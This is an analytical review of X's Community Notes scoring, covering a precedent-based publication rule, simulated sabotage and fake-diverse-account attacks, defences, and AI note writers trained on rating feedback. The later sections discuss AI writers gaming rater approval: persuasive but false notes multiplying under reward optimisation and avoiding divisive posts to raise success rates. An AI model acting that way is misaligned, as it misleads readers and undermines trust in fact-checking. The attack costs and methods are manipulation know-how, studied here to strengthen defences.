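According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, public criticism of slow notes led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. Laprevotte describes a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which X introduced around then to publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte also proposes keeping the existing system and adding a rule that would publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes X has already published.

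The rule splits raters into two sides by the sign of their viewpoint score. For each side, it records the support, the opposition, the number of raters and how many of them are far from the centre. It measures support and opposition relative to each rater's usual generosity and caps how much one rating can contribute. One note is at least as strong as another if, on each side, it has at least as much support, no more opposition, at least as many raters and at least as many raters far from the centre.

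A new note must be at least as strong as five published ones, and no note that X rejected may be at least as strong as it. Its total support must be equivalent to at least about eight typical ratings. It must also still meet all these conditions after adding one imaginary, maximally hostile rating on either side. Under this rule, an extra favourable rating can never disqualify a note, provided the estimates of raters' generosity and viewpoint stay fixed.

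Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 in the order they arrived. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, compared with the 91,670 that X published. To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had shown notes to at random, who are less likely to have found the post through their own interests.

| Who published the note | Notes | "Helpful" share among randomly assigned ratings |
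|---|---|---|
| Both | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The notes the rule added were about as good as those that only X published. Using both systems would raise the share of notes published from 10.7% to 14.9%. For notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours, so it helps most with the slowest cases.

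X fixes a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, and by then 34% of the rule's early additions no longer met its conditions. Laprevotte suggests rechecking the additions until that point, which would leave 22,351 notes with a helpful share of 91.0%, about the same as X's own. But readers would already have seen the notes that X later withdrew. The rule also makes it harder for coordinated accounts to suppress a note but easier for them to promote one.

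Lowering the threshold is a simpler change that might work about as well. When Laprevotte tried this in a reconstruction of the Gaussian scorer, the notes added only by the lower threshold scored about two percentage points higher than those added only by the precedent rule. The replay also used old ratings, so it can't show how making a note public would have changed the way people rated it.

### Viewpoint as structure, not error

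The Dawid–Skene model attributes disagreement to differences in raters' error rates, while the bridging model attributes it to differences in viewpoint, and having a viewpoint doesn't by itself make a rater unreliable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always accept true notes on a political subject and reject false ones, while the other 40 always do the opposite. Dawid–Skene treats the larger group as accurate, as it did with the raters who preferred shorter answers, so it would label every note incorrectly if the group sizes were reversed.

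The bridging model publishes no notes in either case, because it fits a steep line to every note. It therefore never displays the larger camp's falsehoods, but it also withholds true notes that only one camp knows to be true.

During the 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles, an automated news feed loaded the candidates in two groups a minute apart. Posts claimed that one update to the count had added 24,000 votes, none of them for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt, when he had in fact received 21,870. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, many with links to official results, but none of the 60 appeared.

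A tool that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from notes that divide raters put nearly all of these notes in the second group, so a shortage of ratings wasn't the problem. Publishing by precedent probably wouldn't have helped either, since it requires support from both sides. DiResta concludes that the system may determine only whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true.

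The team behind Community Notes accepts and defends this limit. In the interview, Coleman, who leads the product, argues that a correct note is of little use if it won't inform people, and that notes which seem unfair could reduce trust in the whole system. That concern is reasonable, but in the team's own survey, notes chosen by the old 84% rule also made readers 22% less likely, on average, to believe misleading posts. A note can therefore inform people without passing the bridging test. The published results don't show whether those notes worked equally well for readers on both sides.

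Bridging doesn't protect against errors that both sides share. If people on the left and right all find a fluent but false note convincing, its line is flat and its intercept is high, just as they would be for a good note. The single axis also can't represent other differences between raters, such as expertise. If one rater in ten has the expertise to spot a mistake, and experts are spread evenly across the political spectrum, the model treats their objections as noise and the other nine raters keep the note's intercept high. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second axis, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one. They had 3,261 raters at the time and planned to add more axes as the number of contributors grew.

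## Attacks on Community Notes and the defences

Bridging stops one camp from publishing a note just by outnumbering the other, but a group can still attack the system in two ways. It can vote down good notes so that they never appear, or its members can pose as people with opposing views and all rate a bad note as helpful. Because X's code and ratings are public, researchers can test both attacks without touching the live site.

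### Errors without an attacker

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness score and a true slope, and each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a viewpoint. They then generated 1.84 million ratings from the formula the algorithm assumes. The ratings were sparse, as they are on X. The average note had about 92 ratings, and the average rater rated less than 1% of the notes.

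They knew the true values, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. They counted a note as truly helpful if its true values met the algorithm's conditions for publishing, including a score above 0.40. They compared the sparse simulation with a smaller one in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. All raters in both simulations were honest.

| Error | Meaning | Everyone rates everything | Sparse ratings |
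|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes not published | 1.3% | Above 40%, at worst over 80% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% | At worst nearly 80% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that are published | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

The last two measures can look good while the first two look bad. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the algorithm publishes 150 of them and 70 unhelpful ones. Infiltration is 10% and waste is 19%, but half the helpful notes are unpublished and 32% of the published notes are unhelpful.

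Suppression was worst when raters differed greatly in leniency. Pollution was worst when the notes were strongly slanted, partly by definition, since few of those notes met the slope condition and so almost any note the algorithm published counted as a mistake. In their mildest sparse condition, Truong and colleagues report lower suppression and pollution, at 30–40%, and the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection would have been. The main problem was that good notes stayed hidden, which is consistent with the low publication rates on X.

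Sparsity probably explains much of the difference between the two simulations, but the notes in the larger one also varied more in helpfulness.

### Twelve percent of raters

Truong and colleagues then added uncoordinated saboteurs, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The same happened when more than 20% of raters did it about 70% of the time. They simulated each combination only once, so these thresholds are approximate.

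Saboteurs who make up 12% of raters could defeat the other 88% because good and mediocre notes get similar ratings. Under the formula that generates the ratings, roughly 92% of honest raters would call an unslanted note with a true score of 0.39 helpful, compared with about 99% for a note with a true score of 0.60. If the saboteurs reverse their votes on the better note, its share of helpful ratings drops to about 87%. They don't reverse their votes on the mediocre note because it is just below the threshold, so it now ranks above the better one.

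The simulated saboteurs know every note's true score and change their behaviour at exactly 0.40. Real saboteurs would misjudge some notes, and would probably do less to push mediocre notes above good ones.

The algorithm filters out raters who too often contradict its provisional verdicts. This filter removed nearly all the saboteurs when there were few of them, but it suddenly stopped working when their share reached about 12%. The provisional verdicts include the saboteurs' votes, so once those votes change enough verdicts, the saboteurs look accurate.

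For example, suppose a saboteur rates 20 unhelpful notes honestly and marks down 20 helpful ones. If the provisional verdicts are all correct, 20 of the saboteur's 40 ratings match them. That is 50%, below the required two-thirds, so the filter removes the saboteur. But if the attack has left 12 of the helpful notes without a verdict, the ratings on those notes no longer count. The saboteur now matches 20 out of 28, or 71%, and stays.

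Dawid–Skene has the same weakness. Truong and colleagues suggest looking instead for raters who undervalue published notes. That could help while some good notes are still being published, but not once none are.

### Suppressing one side's notes

A political group would be more likely to target notes that correct its own side. In the simulations, saboteurs who marked down only helpful notes with one slant had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes with the opposite slant were almost unaffected. Even when the filter caught many of these saboteurs, most of the raters it removed were honest.

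The 20% figure assumes that honest raters aren't polarised and choose notes regardless of their slant. When Truong and colleagues changed those assumptions, the share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. X's raters are politically divided, so the lower figures may be more realistic.

A sudden drop in the number of notes published for one side could reveal such an attack. But the attack also makes the algorithm's estimates of slant less accurate, so anyone looking for this drop would need another way to tell which side each note belongs to.

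Twelve percent of X's 1.15 million raters would be about 138,000 people. The simulation spreads saboteurs evenly across all notes, but a real group can choose its targets, and 12% of the raters on a note with 57 ratings is about seven people.

Laprevotte used a reconstruction of X's core scorer to test attacks on individual notes. Each account in the test already had a rating history and added one rating to the target note.

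| Coordinated accounts | Unpublished notes pushed above the threshold | Published notes pushed below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Suppression is much easier than promotion because published notes tend to score only just above the threshold of 0.40. Their median score in the reconstruction was 0.416. The reconstruction reproduces X's decisions only moderately well and leaves out several safeguards, so the difference between the columns is more reliable than the exact percentages.

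Adding Laprevotte's rule of publishing by precedent would cut the share of notes that one account can suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, because an attacker would have to defeat both systems to hide a note. But it would raise the share that five accounts can promote from 4.0% to 17.7%, because a bad note would need to pass only one.

### Agreement between people who only appear to disagree

A group needs support from both sides to promote a bad note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied whether a group could fake that support in *Gaming Consensus*. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, X's sister company, and the lead author is a former intern on that team. They have an interest in how secure the product looks, although here they report a weakness in it.

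The algorithm infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so one person can control several accounts and give them rating histories typical of opposing sides. If the accounts later rate the same note favourably, the algorithm counts this as agreement between opponents. In a simulation, the algorithm assigned 100 controlled accounts viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range found among real raters.

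Selvam and colleagues then took real notes less than two weeks old and estimated how many added ratings would raise each note's score to 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings.

| Notes included | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Score below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Score below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
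| Score below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the abstract of *Gaming Consensus* assumes that attackers can take up any viewpoint found among real raters, while the 7.0% figure uses only the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. A good note can score low because it has had few ratings, so neither figure is the share of *false* notes that a group could publish. The notes that raters had clearly rejected all needed at least ten more ratings. The estimate also stops when the score reaches 0.40, without checking the separate limit on slope, so some of these notes might still not appear.

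Some of the study's other choices make the attack look harder than it is. For instance, every added account had average leniency, but a "helpful" rating from an account that usually rates harshly would raise a note's score more.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about $30 a note. Ten accounts need ten phone numbers, at about $3 a month each, and the ten votes add 50 cents of labour, or 5 cents each. The estimate excludes the time needed to build convincing account histories. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same rate per vote. But a group could use the same accounts on many notes, so the cost per note could fall well below $30.

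### When a "not helpful" vote raises the score

The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The score is the height of a fitted line at the political centre, and the line can be high there even if nobody near the centre has rated the note.

Suppose all of a note's raters have viewpoints near −0.5 and call it helpful, and then someone at −1 calls it not helpful. The best-fitting line now rises from −1 to −0.5 and, because it is straight, keeps rising towards zero. The algorithm therefore predicts that people in the centre will like the note even more, and it has no ratings from the centre or the other side to correct this prediction.

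Selvam and colleagues describe such cases as rare, and the steeper slope could keep the note from appearing. Requiring ratings from both sides also helps, because those ratings constrain the fitted line where it would otherwise be a guess. Still, the effect is the reverse of Laprevotte's finding that a "helpful" rating can lower a score, and together they mean that raters can't always tell whether their vote will raise or lower a score.

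### The safeguards missing from the tests

Selvam and colleagues describe several safeguards that X uses in addition to the formula, including one it added because of their study. Most of these safeguards only make it harder to publish a note, so they protect better against attempts to promote notes than attempts to suppress them.

| Safeguard | Against promoting a bad note | Against suppressing a good one |
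|---|---|---|
| Detecting raters whose votes are suspiciously correlated | Can discard the group's ratings, especially if it reuses accounts | Can also discard the group's ratings |
| Recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters | Can delay notes that depend on heavily used accounts | Little, since it can only hold notes back |
| Requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side | Little, since the group can supply both sides | None |
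| Recalculating scores from solicited ratings only | Greatly increases the number of accounts needed | None, since it can only block notes |

Detecting correlated raters is the most direct defence against a group that pretends to have diverse viewpoints, because its accounts repeatedly rate the same targets. A group that attacks once and then abandons its accounts leaves much less of this pattern. Detection also has to avoid penalising honest raters who follow the same news and share the same opinions.

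The last safeguard in the table is the new one. Contributors rate some notes because they come across them and others because X asks them to, through a notification or a "Needs Your Help" feed. X now calculates a second score from only the ratings it asked for. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note doesn't appear.

Choosing raters at random makes an attack more expensive because a group can no longer send all its accounts to the target note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, a group would need about 1,000 accounts to receive ten invitations, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. The 1% rate is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that accounts can't improve their chances of an invitation, for example by being more active. Random assignment also made attacks on Chatbot Arena more expensive.

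X also holds some notes back briefly while it gathers more ratings, and tries to predict which notes will later lose their status. Publication draws attention to a note, so a bad one may attract enough honest objections to take it down.

The experiments included none of these safeguards. Truong and colleagues tested the formula and the filter for bad raters, and Selvam and colleagues tested only the formula. Their results show how much protection the other safeguards must provide, but not how often an attack on X would succeed. Selvam and colleagues don't report how many manipulated notes the new check has blocked, although the team at X is best placed to measure this.

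### Giving careful raters more weight

The bridging formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's score once it has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose adding one number per rater:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u\, i_n+f_u f_n$$

The quality sensitivity $\rho_u$ measures how strongly a rater's votes follow the note intercept $i_n$. It can't be negative. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 counts the same as in the existing system, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0 has no effect on the score.

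Let $d_{un}$ be rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ after subtracting $\mu$, leniency and the effect of viewpoint. The method alternates between two updates:

$$i_n=\frac{\sum_u \rho_u d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2+\lambda},\qquad \rho_u=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_n i_n d_{un}+\lambda'}{\sum_n i_n^2+\lambda'}\right)$$

The first sums a note's ratings, giving more weight to sensitive raters. The second checks whether a rater tends to rate better notes higher. The penalties $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ pull scores toward 0 and sensitivities toward 1, so a new rater starts with normal influence.

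Suppose eight raters, each with a sensitivity of 1, have adjusted ratings of 0.5 for a note, and two others have adjusted ratings of −0.5. If we ignore the penalty, the existing method gives the note a score of 0.30. If the two objectors each have a sensitivity of 0.48, the score is 0.42, and the note can appear.

This is a reliability score like those in Dawid–Skene and BoRaEM, but it measures agreement only after removing the effect of viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues tried a simpler method, giving more weight to raters whose votes the model predicts well, but this favoured raters with extreme viewpoints, because committed partisans are easy to predict. Their own measure had almost no correlation with how extreme a rater was (−0.075).

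The model was fitted to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. Sensitivity appears to be a real trait. When each person's ratings were split in half and sensitivity was estimated from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50. Most adjustments were small. The median rater kept almost exactly normal weight, and the lowest 1% had weights of 0.48 or less.

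The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing one to reach the same accuracy, which could help notes get published sooner. But "accuracy" here means closeness to each model's own later estimate, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well. The test also used only notes that eventually got at least 200 ratings, far more than most notes receive. Simulated data gave better evidence because the correct answers were known. There, the new model cut the error by only about 6% with no bad raters, but by 37% when half the raters were bad.

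To test coordinated suppression, Goyal and colleagues added false ratings to the real data. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters with similar views, and each group gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the other side.

| Raters per group | Reduction in squared displacement of targeted notes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 31.4% |

The method reduces but doesn't prevent the damage from this attack, and squaring makes the benefit look larger. A 38.8% reduction in squared displacement means the typical distance a note moved fell by about 22%, and an 8.2% reduction means it fell by about 4%. The test also doesn't show how many notes would have dropped below the publication threshold.

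It does better at spotting crude behaviour. When the researchers made some raters vote only by viewpoint, vote at random or always vote "helpful", an honest rater had a higher sensitivity than a corrupted one about 96% of the time.

A patient attacker could rate honestly for months to earn a good score, then use it to manipulate ratings on a few targets. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also acknowledge that a large enough group can shift the note scores the model uses to evaluate every rater, as the saboteurs did with the existing filter. The accounts in *Gaming Consensus* would probably keep normal weight too, because a convincing rating history also has to reflect which notes other people find helpful.

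An expert who spots an error that most people miss could lose influence. Goyal and colleagues reply that the expert's sensitivity will recover once the truth spreads and other raters agree. That may happen with a prominent news story, but many notes get few ratings after the first day, which leaves little chance for the consensus to change. Giving newcomers a sensitivity of 0 and making them earn influence would protect better against fake accounts, but it would slow the system down further.

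### Evidence from live systems

There is little public evidence of manipulation on X itself. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 report in *WIRED* that people were marking down notes for political reasons. Such partisan voting is not necessarily coordinated, and bridging is designed to cope with some of it. X's safeguards against groups of raters suggest that the company takes the threat seriously, but they don't show how common manipulation is. Selvam and colleagues say they aimed to find weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and they ran all their experiments offline.

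A lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that the system is safe, because coordinated votes can look like sincere ones. For example, either ordinary partisanship or an organised campaign could explain why none of the Los Angeles election notes appeared. To tell which, investigators would need other information, such as shared devices or messages between raters, which X has more access to than outsiders do.

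Even less is known about the system Meta built from X's open-source algorithm. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned that coordinated networks could abuse the programme. It advised Meta to keep the programme out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed that its protections worked.

Meta told the Board that it requires accounts to be more than six months old and admits contributors gradually and at random. It also said that requiring a unique phone number would deter fake accounts, although the Board describes the rules as allowing two-factor authentication instead. Random admission makes it harder to get a whole group in at once, but it differs from X's check on solicited ratings because admitted contributors can still choose what to rate.

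Like X, Meta infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so the weakness that Selvam and colleagues found could apply there too. An expert who advised the Oversight Board pointed out that the main division the algorithm finds might be between people who like memes and people who don't, rather than a political one. In that case, a group with a single political aim could count as diverse without pretending to be.

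Meta gave the Board some performance figures in confidence, including the number of notes and the average time to consensus. The Board said it therefore couldn't offer an empirical analysis of how well the programme works. Laprevotte says Meta concluded that its system is too vulnerable to manipulation to expand, but cites the Board's opinion, in which the warning comes from the Board.

In its reply to the Board, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta agreed to carry out part of the main recommendation and to keep the Board informed about the expansion. The reply contains no data on attempted manipulation or on how well the safeguards work. Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries on 9 September 2026, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

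Meta has publicly defended the programme by citing its volume. It said that notes in the United States now appear on twice as many posts a day as independent fact-checks did. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found that 3.0% of them had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% for X. A low figure could mean that nobody wrote a note, that raters disagreed or that a group voted the notes down, and outsiders would need Meta's rating data to find out which.

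## Training AI note writers on Community Notes ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the ratings that determine which notes appear on X to help train AI models to write notes, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). AI models would write notes alongside people, and human raters alone would decide which notes appear. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X.

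### A bridging score as the reward

In RLCF, a reward model predicts how several kinds of user would rate a draft note. The Community Notes formula turns those predictions into a note intercept, and training makes the AI writer more likely to produce notes with high intercepts.

Suppose a fifth of raters have a viewpoint of −1 and the rest +1, and $\mu$ plus leniency is 0.2 for everyone. If we ignore the penalties, two drafts might score as follows.

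| Draft | Predicted rating at −1 | Predicted rating at +1 | Average over all raters | Predicted note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A reward based on the average rating would favour A, while RLCF would favour B.

Li and colleagues suggest predicting individual ratings instead of the final score. Every rating then becomes a training example, whereas each note has only one final score. They warn that a model trained only to maximise the intercept would quickly settle on a safe, bland style. They would add a reward for notes that try a new style, framing or line of research, but leave its design to future work.

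### Choosing notes with a simulated jury

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) had already tested the scoring half of this idea. Its system used a predicted bridging score to choose among finished notes, but didn't train the model that wrote them. For each post, GPT-4o-mini combined the notes people had already proposed into 100 candidates. The system dropped candidates that were biased, speculative or too long, or that added new links, and a simulated jury scored the rest.

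Each juror represents a real contributor, described by the leniency and viewpoint that Community Notes had estimated. A neural network, built with 2.1 million past ratings, combines those two numbers with the text of the post and the note to estimate the probability of each possible rating. The system then draws a rating at random according to those probabilities, because always taking the most likely one would produce too many "helpful" ratings. Finally, it fits the note's intercept to the jury's ratings. In tests on real notes, the jury and the real raters had the same favourite on 70% of posts, but on only 49% of posts with more than three notes.

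In the main experiment, 42 Americans, split equally between left and right, preferred Supernotes to the best existing notes 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are leads of about 1.1 and 0.47 points. The jury therefore accounted for roughly two-fifths of the advantage and the AI rewriting for the rest, although the two tests used different people.

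The experiment included only posts where the jury predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and score above 0.40, the threshold for publication. When De and colleagues calculated scores from the participants' ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Only about five people rated each note, so the penalty on notes with few ratings probably lowered both figures. But choosing the note with the highest predicted score out of 100 also favours notes that the jury overrates. RLCF would optimise much more strongly for high scores, which would make such errors more serious.

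### What X has trained

The closest known attempt at RLCF is CN Grok, a version of X's chatbot model with extra training on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says the training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful". It doesn't specify the training method or the reward, so it's unclear whether CN Grok is an example of RLCF. No published experiment appears to train a note writer on a predicted note intercept.

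CN Grok is part of the Community Writer, a larger system that also uses the ordinary Grok 4.20. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones while using only 22% of all ratings. Much of this success comes from careful selection of posts and notes. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note, several others reject weak drafts, and another monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. From its largest feed, the system took in 682,889 posts, drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 got a published note.

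Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for CN Grok, although X probably has the data to do so. When both models wrote an acceptable note, the system submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing those pairs would help show whether the training improved the notes, though the two models also had different prompts. Outsiders would struggle to run their own test because X forbids using its content to train a foundation or frontier model.

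Other systems use feedback to improve individual notes. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which contributors suggest changes to an AI draft. X's Keith Coleman also described the feature as a way to make models smarter (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 such notes. Feedback made the drafts more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. But these notes were published less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and a key reason was that too few people took part.

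*Better with Experience* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes health notes and learns by storing its past attempts. It uses these memories to guide how it searches for sources and frames a note, but never as evidence for a claim.

### AI writers compared with human writers

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026. It identified 27 AI accounts, 24 of which together wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes in that period.

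| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Published, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Published, among political notes | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Total ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes also cited more links than human notes, averaging 2.2 compared with 1.4. Raters who disliked an AI note were less likely to call it biased or speculative than raters who disliked a human note.

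But the AI and human writers wrote about different posts. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged or questioned, whereas people can write about any post. X also lets an AI writer submit more notes if its earlier ones succeed. Both policies would raise the AI publication rate even if AI and human notes were equally good.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Their AI writer produced 1,614 notes on X over three months, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. Of the human notes, 18.02% were published, compared with 13.07% of the AI notes. However, the AI notes often arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score.

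To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference in publication rates was not statistically significant. AI notes therefore seem somewhat better received when the same people judge both, but the gap in raw publication rates depends heavily on which posts a writer covers and how early its notes arrive.

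The AI advantage also varied with raters' viewpoints. In one of their models, it was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

### Notes that please raters

Li and colleagues worry that a model trained on helpfulness ratings could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, and might also assemble convincing evidence for a false claim. Bridging does not protect against such notes if they convince raters on both sides.

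Training could make persuasive but false notes much more common. Suppose they make up 5% of a model's notes, and their predicted scores are 0.1 higher than those of its accurate notes. Under the standard RLHF objective with a penalty strength of $\tau=0.05$, training raises their share to 28%. With $\tau=0.02$, it reaches 89%.

The field results can't rule this out, because R Street Institute, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all measure success mainly by how people rated the notes. Independent experts would need to check a sample of published AI notes for accuracy. Li and colleagues also suggest giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against a note, though these assistants could make the same mistakes as the AI note writer.

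A writer can also raise its success rate by avoiding difficult posts. In the Community Writer's largest feed, its first filter removed about a quarter of the posts that had a published note written by people. Some of those posts may have been poor candidates for an AI writer. But a reward for publication doesn't penalise a writer for ignoring a misleading post, so the writer has a reason to skip subjects on which the two sides rarely agree.

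AI note writers already add notes to posts that raters think don't need them. R Street Institute found that raters marked the note as unnecessary in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of these notes fact-checked jokes. The institute estimated that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

### More notes than raters can judge

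AI can produce far more notes than volunteers can rate. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. R Street Institute counted 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings and projected that 6,193 of them would have been published with enough ratings. That projection is probably too high, because it assumes that these notes were as good as the ones raters had chosen to rate.

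X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus rejected notes, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An operator who adjusts a prompt to earn a higher limit is optimising for raters' approval, even without training a model.

Deleting weak notes early also saves raters' time, but attackers might exploit it. The Community Writer can delete a note after only three ratings if its deletion model is confident enough, so a small coordinated group might get a good note removed before many others had seen it. A filter also blocks drafts similar to recently deleted notes, so the attack could block later notes on the same subject.

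Li and colleagues feared that people would stop writing notes if AI dominated the system. That had not happened by March 2026, when R Street Institute's data end, and people had kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

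X's AI note writer uses the same public interface as its competitors, and human raters still decide which of its notes appear. Raters can block a note that seems slanted but can't rate one the system never wrote. If one operator produces half of all published notes, its omissions can affect a large part of the programme.

### What bridging would need from preference data

Preference data usually records choices between answers, whereas Community Notes collects a separate rating for each note. The bridging formula adapts easily:

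$$P(A\succ B\mid u)=\sigma\big((i_A-i_B)+f_u(f_A-f_B)\big)$$

Here $i_A$ is the part of answer A's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint, $f_A$ is the answer's slant and $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint. The rater's leniency cancels out because it raises both answers' scores equally. A reward model could estimate $i$ and $f$ from an answer's text, and training could use $i$ alone as the reward.

A model that reads the text could learn something even from pairs with one rater each, just as the Supernotes jury predicts ratings for new notes. But it would still need information about each rater's viewpoint, which requires a record of that person's other choices. Datasets without rater identities, such as HelpSteer2, don't provide that record.

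*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones.

| Dataset | Raters | Median comparisons per rater | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Longer rating histories make it easier to identify a rater's camp. Suppose a quarter of comparisons divide two camps, and raters side with their own camp on 70% of those. A rater with 19 comparisons has judged about five divisive ones, and classifying the rater by the side they took on most of those five would give the wrong camp 16% of the time. With 67 comparisons, about 17 are divisive and the error falls to 4%.

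Having several raters per prompt also matters. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so two people's ratings may differ because of their questions rather than their viewpoints. Community Alignment avoids this by having many people judge the same answers.

The answers must also differ in ways that reveal viewpoints. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are equal, a choice between A and B gives no information about $f_u$. Sampling four answers from a model in the usual way produced an answer reflecting traditional values in only 15% of sets, averaged across models. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and the researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment.

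These features make Community Alignment the best fit among the datasets described here, but even ten raters per prompt is few by the standards of Community Notes. Under the shrinkage formula that Laprevotte derives, an item with ten ratings keeps 53% of its mean residual, while an item with one keeps only 10%. A reward that copied this shrinkage would favour answers simply because more people had rated them. Developers would have to give every answer the same number of raters or correct for the difference.

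MultiPref has longer rater histories but only four judgments per pair. Its raters often disagreed about length and formatting, so the main axis might separate raters who like long answers from those who like short ones. A bridging reward would then favour answers that suit both groups, which could be useful but has little to do with political or moral differences.

Bridging would also keep any bias that both camps share, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little bias in Community Alignment toward agreeing with the user.

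No published reward model for general AI answers appears to use a bridging score, but researchers have applied bridging outside fact-checking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used the Community Notes algorithm, among other methods, to rank statements using votes from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Like Community Notes, that project looked for texts that different groups could agree on.

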